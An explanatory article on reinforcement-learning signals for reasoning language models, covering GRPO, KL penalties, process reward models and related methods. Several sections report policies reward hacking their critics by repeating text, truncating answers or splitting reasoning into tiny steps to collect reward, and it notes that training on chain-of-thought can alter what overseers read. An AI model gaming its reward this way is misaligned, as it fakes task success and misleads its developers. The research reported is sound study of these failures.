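# Reward signals inside language-model reasoning: critics, reinforcement learning during thought, and learning without forgetting

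## Background: reasoning models, rewards and critics

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is updated according to the score for each attempt. The score often depends only on the final answer, but researchers have also tried scoring individual reasoning steps, having a second model comment on them in words, and updating the model while it is still working on a problem. These methods may affect how well a model can correct its own mistakes and keep learning after release. They also matter for safety because people who oversee a model can read its chain of thought for signs of what it is about to do, and a training signal that acts on that text may change what the model writes there.

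### Tokens, weights and context

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand of them. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token.

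The model's weights are the numbers that determine this rule, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights. Its long first phase, pretraining, follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the training text as probable as possible. Hanada (2026) introduces the principle in *Deep Learning for Physicists* with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. The estimated chance of heads is 0.85, because that value makes this result most probable. Pretraining applies the same principle to next tokens instead of coin tosses. The software repeatedly computes a gradient, which gives the direction each weight should move to make the text more probable, and changes the weights slightly in that direction.

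A model's weights stop changing when training ends. In ordinary use, the model only runs forward passes, which read the weights without altering them. The context grows with every token, and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the context, change with it. Rafael Harth's essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) says that language models reason by adjusting their activations, not their weights. If a model writes "wait, that's wrong" halfway through a solution, everything it writes afterwards can depend on that remark, but the next conversation starts from the same weights as before. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

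The architecture allows a developer to update the weights in the middle of a thought, but the update would take far more computation than a forward pass and would need some signal to set its direction. There are also commercial reasons to keep the weights fixed. A provider can serve one set of weights to many customers, who rely on the model behaving consistently and may not want their conversations to alter a model that strangers also use.

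### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning moves the weights in small steps too, but the text comes from the model itself. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $o$ for one complete attempt (a rollout) and $R(o)$ for its reward. The aim is to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\,R(o),$$

where $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $o$. The reward itself offers nothing to differentiate, because it may come from a program that simply compares two answers. The probabilities do depend on the weights, however, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

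$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(o)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o)\right].$$

The method samples some attempts, computes the gradient of each one's log probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward. An attempt's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient has one term per token.

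Raw rewards make a noisy guide. On an easy question nearly every attempt earns 1, and the update then pushes up almost everything the model happened to write. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected anyway. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one and a constant bonus for every attempt cancels out. What remains is the advantage $A$, the amount by which an attempt or token did better than expected:

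$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})\right].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $o_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before it. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage $A_t$ and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If $A_t = 1$ for every token of a human-written text, the formula reduces to the one used in pretraining. Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining in where the text comes from and how much weight each token gets.

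### Rewards, reward models, value functions and critiques

The advantage can come from several different sources, which the literature often conflates. A small example, counting the positive divisors of 72, helps to distinguish them. Since 72 = 2³ × 3², the answer is (3 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 12. A model might factorise 72 correctly, but then multiply the exponents 3 and 2 and answer 6.

The reward is the number given to this attempt, here 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a rule of this kind for mathematics, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The rule scores only the final answer, not the factorisation.

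For tasks with no reference answer, such as writing a helpful email, developers train a reward model, a second network whose output stands in for a human judgement. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy writes completions, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer takes a gradient step. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A reward model is an imperfect learned approximation, and a policy that trains against it long enough tends to exploit its errors, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as a reason for not using trained reward models on reasoning tasks. A process reward model scores single steps instead of whole responses.

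A value function estimates the reward still to come from an unfinished attempt. It might give 0.9 after "72 = 2³ × 3²" and 0.1 after "3 × 2 = 6". The drop shows where the mistake is, even though the reward arrives only at the end. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the algorithms that made reinforcement learning popular for language models, trains a value function alongside the policy and uses it to compute a separate advantage for each token.

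*DeepSeek-R1* argues against using a value network for long reasoning. The network is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds greatly to the memory and computation needed for training. It also has to learn from final outcomes alone. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial attempt is a poor guide to the result. To value an early mistake correctly, the network would have to predict whether the model will later fix it. DeepSeek also compared PPO with its own algorithm, which has no value network, by training a 16-billion-parameter coding model and testing it on the MATH benchmark. In PPO, a setting called λ controls how much the advantages depend on the value network's predictions rather than the final reward. PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's algorithm at the common default of 0.95, but came close at 1.0, where it depends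 on the predictions least. Bad predictions would produce this pattern, though a single model on a single benchmark can't settle the matter for value functions in general.

A written critique of the same attempt might read, "Add one to each exponent before multiplying, because a divisor can contain a prime zero times." This gives the location and nature of the error and how to fix it, which a single number cannot do. The policy gradient can't use the critique directly, because $A_t$ is a number. The critique can be added to the context for a second attempt, where it may help immediately, but its effect ends when the context is discarded. To change the weights, a further procedure has to convert it into scores or target probabilities for tokens.

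In reinforcement learning, "critic" usually means the value function, so "critic-free" means only that an algorithm trains no value function. In work on reasoning, "critic" can also mean any model that judges a piece of reasoning, whether with a number or in prose.

### GRPO with numbers

DeepSeek's algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gets its baseline by having the model attempt the same question several times. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

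$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four attempts at the divisor problem end in 12, 6, 6 and 10, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. One reward is 0.75 above the mean and three are 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = √0.1875 = 0.433. The successful attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. This calculation follows *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Software that divides by one less than the group size gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

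One such update changes the model only slightly, and training consists of many thousands of them. Suppose the whole problem depended on a single choice between a right and a wrong token, and the model gave the right one a probability of 25%. With a step size of 0.1 on the two scores that determine the choice, the update from this group would raise that probability to about 26.7%.

| Successes among four attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
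|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to score |

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. Either way, the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. Larger groups make this rarer. The training runs in *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 attempts per question, and a lone success among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. But if the model solves a question one time in a hundred, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time.

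Researchers disagree about the division by the standard deviation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a widely used variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops it to avoid a biased gradient; the four attempts above would then get +0.75 and −0.25. Yao and colleagues treat the division as part of the algorithm's objective. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO on average follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ rather than that of the success rate $p$. The slope of this function is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The two positions are compatible because a gradient that is biased for maximizing $p$ is correct for maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. In practice, the division gives more weight to questions the model nearly always fails, which seems useful, but it gives the same extra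 weight to questions the model has nearly mastered, where the case is weaker.

Another limitation of GRPO is that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as Yao and colleagues note. If the successful attempt began with a false start that the model later abandoned, the false start gets +1.73, the same as the decisive line. In the attempts that ended in 6, the correct factorisation gets −0.58. Averaging over many attempts corrects some of this, since correct factorisations turn up in successes more often than in failures, but it takes a lot of attempts. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment, and most proposals for judging the reasoning itself try to do it better.

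### How far the policy moves

An update that makes some tokens more probable makes others less so, and the loss can fall on abilities that the reward does not measure. When training on something new destroys a large part of a model's old abilities, researchers speak of catastrophic forgetting. The usual gauge of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in the text it is

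$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this round of training.

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities. Swapping the models gives 0.511, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

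GRPO subtracts a small multiple of this divergence from its objective. Implementations commonly estimate it from only the token the model wrote, with the formula $u - \ln u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference probability divided by the current one. In the example, a "yes" contributes 0.143 and a "no" contributes 2.391. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these average to 0.368, which matches the divergence calculated earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* used a multiple of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed drift within each 400-step stretch but set no fixed limit on total drift.

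The penalty for diverging from the reference model also raises a credit-assignment problem. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how far they diverge from the reference, but the usual penalty for each token counts only the divergence at that token. Yao and colleagues also count the divergence that follows it. In their main experiment with a large model, this raised the share of mathematics problems that the model solved at least once in 16 tries.

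On-policy training uses attempts that the current model produced, while off-policy training uses text from another source, such as an older version of the model, a different model or a person. The policy gradient is an average over the current model's own attempts, so strictly speaking it holds only for on-policy training. Actual training runs are slightly off-policy. *R$^3$L* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the copy of the model that generates attempts is updated to match the trained one only every few steps. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so the attempts in the last batch came from weights that were fifteen updates old.

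To correct for the gap, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the old ones. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.12 has a ratio of 1.2. GRPO also clips this ratio to keep one batch of old attempts from changing the policy too much. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its ratio passes 1.2. These corrections work well when the gap is small, but they help much less with text that the current model would almost never have written.

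### Byrnes's thought assessors

The rewards and advantages described so far act on a model during training. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher who studies the brain as a learning algorithm, thinks the human brain constantly judges every thought in a comparable way. In the series announced in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning in which the cortex learns largely from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold an innate, evolved reward function.

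In rough outline, the proposed mechanism starts with a "thought generator", which produces a thought such as a plan, a memory or an image. Learned predictors called "thought assessors", perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, then each forecast one signal that matters to the innate circuits, such as whether a sweet taste is on the way. The innate circuits combine these forecasts into an overall evaluation of the thought, called its valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can lead to action or further thoughts. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the generator produces another. For example, someone who thinks of going to the gym, and then of going to a café instead, compares the two thoughts this way before setting off. The innate circuits also receive their own sensory input. When this input contradicts a forecast, they override the forecast, and the correction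 trains the assessor.

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the assessor that guesses valence is a value function that goes on running, and learning, throughout life. A language model in ordinary use has no separate part of that sort. PPO's value network helps to compute updates and plays no part once training is over, and GRPO never had one. Harth, who builds on similar ideas, describes language models as thought generators without a dedicated assessor. Harth allows that the generator can do some assessing itself, as when a reasoning model checks its conclusion and starts again, and leaves open whether that is enough. (The same essay guesses that the models of early 2025 could manage about four dependent steps of reasoning. Later models have left that figure far behind, which is some evidence that a generator can get a long way by checking its own text.)

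Byrnes presents this hypothesis as a personal view, not a consensus of neuroscience. Researchers who believe that evolution gave the cortex specialised innate modules, such as Steven Pinker, would reject the premise that it learns from scratch. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not show that a language model needs the same parts as a brain, and Byrnes regards language models and brain-like systems as profoundly different classes of algorithm. The contrast is still useful because it separates two things that ordinary training combines: judging a line of thought and changing the weights in response.

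### Three timescales

The shortest timescale is a single chain of thought. A critic can score or comment on a half-finished solution, and the model can then continue, back up or try another branch without changing its weights. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) calls this inference refinement and separates it from model optimization, which stores the improvement in the weights. Gains from refinement alone last only as long as the context, unless another system stores them.

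A signal can also act across many attempts at one problem. GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem, but ordinary training spends little time on any one problem. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step for the first model used 32 questions, and the full run of 10,400 steps went through the data about 1.6 times. Test-time training instead keeps updating the weights on the problem the model has to solve, for as long as the budget lasts.

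Continual learning aims for lasting improvement from experience, over months and across many tasks, after the main training has ended. New updates have to build on earlier ones without erasing them. One approach, described in *Learning, Fast and Slow* (ICML 2026), treats the model's parameters as "slow" weights and an optimized context as "fast" weights, and lets the context absorb what is specific to a task. Compared with reinforcement learning on the parameters alone, this method needed as little as a third of the samples, ended with up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model, and caused less forgetting.

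People disagree about how much a language model can learn from its context. Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that real continual learning has to change the weights. In his thought experiment, a model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which in turn requires earlier ideas, and a forward pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to work through this sequence. The next pass starts over with the same weights. On this view, any notes the model has written in the meantime only add to the textbook material in its context.

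The best reply in the discussion below the essay is that writing removes the limit on sequential steps, because the last layer's output becomes a token that the first layer reads on the next pass. A model could write explanations that its own early layers process quickly, and reinforcement learning could train it to write them well. Byrnes answers that no text, however good, could convey eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. Nobody had run the experiment when they argued. Both sides accept that a model can do a great deal by recombining concepts it already has, without any change to its weights, but they disagree about concepts that pretraining never supplied.

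## A critic that scores every step: process reward models

GRPO penalises the correct factorisation of 72 along with the bad multiplication that follows it, because both belong to an attempt that failed. A process reward model could give the two steps different scores. It is usually a language model that reads the problem and a partial solution and outputs a number for the latest step. Researchers first used such critics to choose among finished solutions, and only later to train the model that writes them. Training is harder because the model, unlike a finished solution, can change in ways that raise its score without improving its reasoning. DeepSeek left process reward models out of R1's training.

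### Step labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of step and outcome scoring on a language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. People read each problem, its reference solution and a solution by the model, then marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

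Training the other critic required only the answer key. It learned to predict at each step whether the finished solution would end in the right answer. To compare the critics, the team had the model write 96 solutions per problem. For each critic, they grouped the solutions by final answer, added up the critic's scores in each group, and chose the answer with the highest total. They then selected the highest-scoring solution in that group.

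The final answer was wrong on 14.1% of problems with the critic trained on step labels, 14.8% with the critic trained on outcomes, and 22.3% with a plain majority vote. Among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found reasoning errors in 3.5% with the step-trained critic and 4.4% with the outcome-trained one, but the raters disagreed so much that the ranges (0.5–6.5% and 0.6–8.3%) largely overlap.

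The outcome-trained critic's predictions matched the human step labels better than they matched the outcome labels it had learned from, which helps explain why the gap was so small. Bad reasoning on a grade-school problem probably rarely leads to the right answer, so a critic can predict the outcome largely by spotting bad steps. The choice of signal mattered more in reinforcement learning. Among models that had seen only five worked examples, training only on whether the final answer was right left reasoning errors in at least 12.4% of correctly answered problems. Training on the outcome critic's scores instead cut this to 5.5%.

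Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a wider gap on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their labellers at OpenAI marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, producing a dataset of about 800,000 labels called PRM800K. The team deliberately showed labellers solutions that the current critic rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and retrained the critic as labels came in. With 1,860 solutions per problem to choose from, the step-trained critic picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems, the outcome-trained critic for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the outcome critic learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a training set ten times larger than the labelled one and with no solutions in common. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed throughout, so the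 experiment did not test what happens when a policy learns from the critic.

Ranking solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes taking the minimum or the average. For step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.15, the minimum 0.2 and the average 0.73. An average can therefore stay high despite a fatal mistake if there are enough good steps, which becomes a problem once a policy can add steps at will.

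### Step labels from continuations

Expert labels are expensive, so later work generated labels by sampling from a model instead. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an early system of this kind, Math-Shepherd, which cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and labels the step with the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If 6 of 8 completions succeed after step 3 but only 1 of 8 after step 4, the estimated value drops from 0.75 to 0.125, which suggests an error in step 4.

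Eight continuations are enough to detect a drop of 0.625, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference (about 0.19). A drop from 6 successes to 5 could easily be chance. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses eight continuations per step for its baseline critic, so a 20-step solution needs 160. Generating that many is manageable for a fixed dataset, but much less so during reinforcement learning, when the policy keeps changing and old labels become outdated.

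The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may notice the error in step 4 and recover, so the bad step gets a good label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives this as one reason why critics trained on such labels tolerate flawed solutions that reach the right answer. It proposes keeping a label only when the continuations agree with a second language model that judges the step directly. Another way to use fewer labels is to have the critic write out its own check of each step. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, a critic that did this beat conventional ones while using 1% of PRM800K's labels.

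A trained step critic can also help a model correct itself without changing the model's weights. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, the critic scores each step of a finished attempt, and the model rewrites everything from the lowest-scoring step onwards.

### Correctness, chance of success and progress

Human labels and continuation labels measure different things. Suppose the model solves the divisor problem half the time, and one attempt goes as follows.

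| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I need the number of positive divisors of 72." | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2. "72 = 2³ × 3²." | yes | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3. "The exponents are 3 and 2." | yes | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4. "3 × 2 = 6." | no | 0.125 | −0.625 |

Whether a step is correct depends on the step and the mathematics, not on who continues the solution. But scoring steps by correctness gives full marks to step 1, which only restates the question. It is also a poor fit for models that explore. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that an incorrect step can help a model by ruling out a branch of the search.

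The chance of success is a value function. It rates the whole solution so far rather than the latest step, so step 3 gets 0.75 because step 2 had already put the solution in a good position. Progress is the change in that chance from one step to the next, so it gives credit to the step that earned it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) argues for this measure and for having a separate model, the "prover", write the continuations. The choice of prover matters because one that always succeeds or always fails, whatever the steps so far, would show no progress at any step.

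### Why progress rewards cancel out

Rewarding progress also has a mathematical advantage. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding rewards of a certain form doesn't change which policy is best. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to reasoning steps.

Let $s_t$ be the question together with the first $t$ steps, and let the potential $\Phi(s_t)$ be any number that depends only on $s_t$, such as the estimated chance of success. Without discounting, the shaped reward for step $t$ is

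$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of every finished attempt is defined as zero, the total reward is the original reward minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Since $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the question, every attempt at that question loses the same amount. The ranking of attempts, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

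In the divisor example, the shaping terms are 0, +0.25, 0 and −0.625, followed by −0.125 when the model submits its answer and the potential goes to zero. All five add up to −0.5. The shaping terms in a successful attempt also add up to −0.5, but it gets 1 for the right answer. Success therefore still scores 1 more than failure, as it did without shaping, but the large penalty now falls on the step that caused the failure.

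Simply adding up step scores has no such protection. If each correct step earns 0.9, a four-step solution earns 3.6, plus 1 for the right answer, while forty correct restatements of the question earn 36 without solving it. Under shaping, a restatement earns zero because it doesn't change the chance of success.

The guarantee concerns the best policy, not the speed of learning or the quality of each update. From step $t$ onwards, the shaped rewards add up to the final reward minus $\Phi(s_{t-1})$, so an algorithm that uses the whole sum treats the potential as a baseline, much as PPO treats its value function. With such an algorithm, a poor critic adds noise but doesn't change the goal of training. An algorithm that uses only the change from one step to the next gets sharper credit assignment but is also affected by the critic's mistakes. If the potential of a finished attempt is not zero,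 the total includes the critic's score for that attempt, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### Repetition and truncation

Policies exploit step critics in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, against an ordinary step critic with no check on the final answer. The reward rose quickly while test accuracy fell, and the answers became long stretches of repeated text. One reason, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), is that summing scores over steps also accumulates the critic's errors, and the policy learns to produce the steps that the critic overrates.

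Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite in *PRPO*. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, its answers shrank until it produced only short, meaningless strings. They hypothesize that below-average scores early in an attempt drive the model to stop. Suppose four early steps each have an advantage of −0.3 and a fifth has +0.8. The total is −0.4, so the update makes the model less likely to reach the good fifth step. They describe their mathematical argument for this hypothesis as incomplete.

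Repetition and truncation may both come from how the scores are centred. If an ordinary step earns a positive reward, the policy can raise its total by writing more steps, and if it earns a negative one, by stopping sooner. If so, a critic could rank steps perfectly and still ruin a policy. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a compatible recommendation, to judge a critic by the policy it produces, because labels precise enough to make its step scores trustworthy are hard to get.

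One remedy changes how the scores combine. The PURE algorithm, which the survey also describes, gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, and gives later steps zero. With scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the first three steps each get 0.2 and the fourth gets zero, so good steps after the worst one add nothing. Ding and colleagues object that this discards the critic's information about the better steps. Zhang and colleagues also note that the team that developed PURE found it prone to reward hacking without a check on the final answer.

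Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a critic that estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first fatal mistake, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is $\log(1-h_t)$, which is never positive, so repetition can't raise the total. The rewards add up to the log of the critic's estimated probability that the whole attempt is free of fatal mistakes. Trained with this critic and no answer key during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 77.8% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 71.6% with the ordinary step critic and 76.2% with training on final answers. However, the policy is still maximizing a learned estimate, and the shaping theorem can't guarantee that the estimate remains accurate on the attempts that training makes more common.

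### Updating the critic during training

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, tackles that drift by training the critic alongside the policy. New step labels would cost too much, so PRIME gets token scores from outcome labels alone. Its critic is a language model, and its reward for the token at position $t$ compares the critic's probability for that token, $c_t$, with a frozen reference model's, $q_t$:

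$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{c_t}{q_t}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a token scores 0.05 × ln 4 = 0.07 if the reference gives it a probability of 0.1 and the critic gives it 0.4. The token scores add up to a score for the attempt, and the critic learns to make that total high for correct attempts and low for incorrect ones. No label identifies the good tokens, so the critic has to distribute the credit itself by learning which tokens are typical of success. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this method and found that adding step-level labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

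In PRIME, the critic and the reference both start as copies of the policy, so every token score is zero at first. PRIME grades each batch of attempts with an answer key or unit tests, uses the grades to update the critic, and then uses the grades and token scores together to update the policy. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 28.8% before reinforcement learning to 36.9% after 240 steps with outcome rewards alone, and to 41.0% with PRIME. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. In an 800-step run, PRIME led by 3.7 points.

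Updating the critic was essential. A critic pre-trained on 500,000 additional examples and then frozen was initially good at telling right attempts from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed. Critics that kept learning became more accurate. Even with updates, the pre-trained critic did worse than one that started as a copy of the policy.

Cui and colleagues also compared using the critic as a baseline, where its score for the text so far is subtracted from the final reward, with using the same critic as a source of token rewards. The token rewards worked much better. Since these rewards are differences between successive scores, the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added up, and the two advantages differ only by the critic's score for the complete attempt. PRIME's token rewards therefore add a second, learned goal to the answer key, so they are not neutral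 shaping. This is probably why a frozen critic is so harmful.

### Combining step scores with the final answer

PRPO keeps its critic frozen and relies on the final answer to counter the critic's errors. It cuts an attempt into up to six segments at points where the model's next-token prediction was very uncertain, since these points often coincide with words such as "however" or "wait". A 7-billion-parameter critic gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. PRPO subtracts 0.5 from the score, divides by 0.289 (the standard deviation of a uniform distribution on that range), and adds the attempt's outcome reward minus the group average.

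Suppose half of a group of attempts succeed, with rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A mediocre segment with a score of 0.35 gets −0.52 from the critic. In a successful attempt, the +1 brings its total to +0.48, so training doesn't discourage a dull but necessary step. An excellent segment with a score of 0.95 gets +1.56 from the critic, and its total is still +0.56 in a failed attempt.

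On MATH500, PRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from GRPO's 61.2% to 64.4%, and that of the 7B model from 69.8% to 72.0%. A gain of 3.2 points is 16 problems out of 500, and each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. PURE reached 64.2% on the smaller model, one problem fewer than PRPO. PRPO is also sensitive to design choices. Accuracy was 29.8% with segments of equal length and 2.4% with randomly placed boundaries. When Ding and colleagues centred the step scores on the group's average instead of the fixed 0.5, accuracy rose at first and then fell almost to zero from the sixth pass through the data.

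*VeriGate* (2026) describes the central challenge as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of a verified final answer. Some methods restrict when step rewards count. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S* (2026), use them only if every well-formed attempt at a question fails, which is when GRPO has nothing to learn from. Their step reward measures how much the reasoning so far raises the model's own probability of completing a reference solution, so it needs no separate critic. Posterior GRPO, a method for code described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), instead rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct. This prevents a model from earning reward for fine-sounding reasoning that leads to a broken program, but it doesn't help on questions the model can't yet solve.

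### Rewarding the part before the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the critic only to find the first error in a failed attempt. They do this because people can usually agree on where a solution first goes wrong, and benchmarks test critics on that, but nobody can say whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7. Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error.

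Failed attempts often contain correct steps. Among 3,000 that Liu and colleagues examined, 88% had at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps came before any error. On eight of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, all 32 attempts failed, but the model reached a solution when it continued from at least one correct opening. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model got 32 new tries from each opening, or up to about a thousand per problem.

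In a failed attempt, VPPO gives each token in the correct opening a reward of 0.5 and the rest zero, then subtracts the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails and each has a correct opening that makes up 34% of its tokens, the average is 0.17. Each token in the opening then gets +0.33 and each remaining token gets −0.17, whereas GRPO would learn nothing from this group.

The policy learned to exploit this method too. Because the method recognises steps by markers such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", the model split its reasoning into many tiny steps. A large step containing an error earns nothing, but its error-free beginning earns a reward as a separate step. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding the reward from the last part of the correct opening, over a stretch as long as the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps, though they acknowledge that they chose the length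 empirically and that the method still depends on markers.

VPPO raised average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 33.7% to 35.4% on Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% on Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% on Qwen3-4B, which had already had further training. Qwen3-8B-Base gained more when it had many attempts, with the share of AIME problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts rising from 53.3% to 59.9%. This fits the idea that protecting correct openings preserves alternative solutions.

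The tests of PRPO and VPPO gave conflicting results for the simplest way to use a step critic, which is to average its scores and mix the result into the final reward. Ding and colleagues found that this beat GRPO on MATH500 at both model sizes. Liu and colleagues, using the same critic, found it did worse than GRPO on all three of their models, both on MATH500 and on average. The base models and training data differ, so both results could be right, but a gain from averaged step scores evidently doesn't carry over from one set-up to another.

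### Steps that a program can check

Some tasks have intermediate steps that software can check, so they don't need a learned critic. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) describes one in medicine. Before reviewers combine the results of clinical trials, they rate each trial's risk of bias by answering set questions from official guidelines. For randomisation, these include whether the trial's paper reports it, whether the method was truly random, and whether anyone could have predicted the sequence. A decision tree then converts the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

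The reward has one part for asking the right question at each step, one for answering it correctly, and one for the final rating. On the main test set, Qwen2.5-7B reached 81.5% accuracy when trained with GRPO on the final rating alone, and adding the step rewards raised this to 87.9%. The F1 score, which here gives equal weight to common and rare ratings, rose from 70.2 to 76.7. On two other test sets, F1 rose by 0.5 and 2.1 points. The model's rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B without this training.

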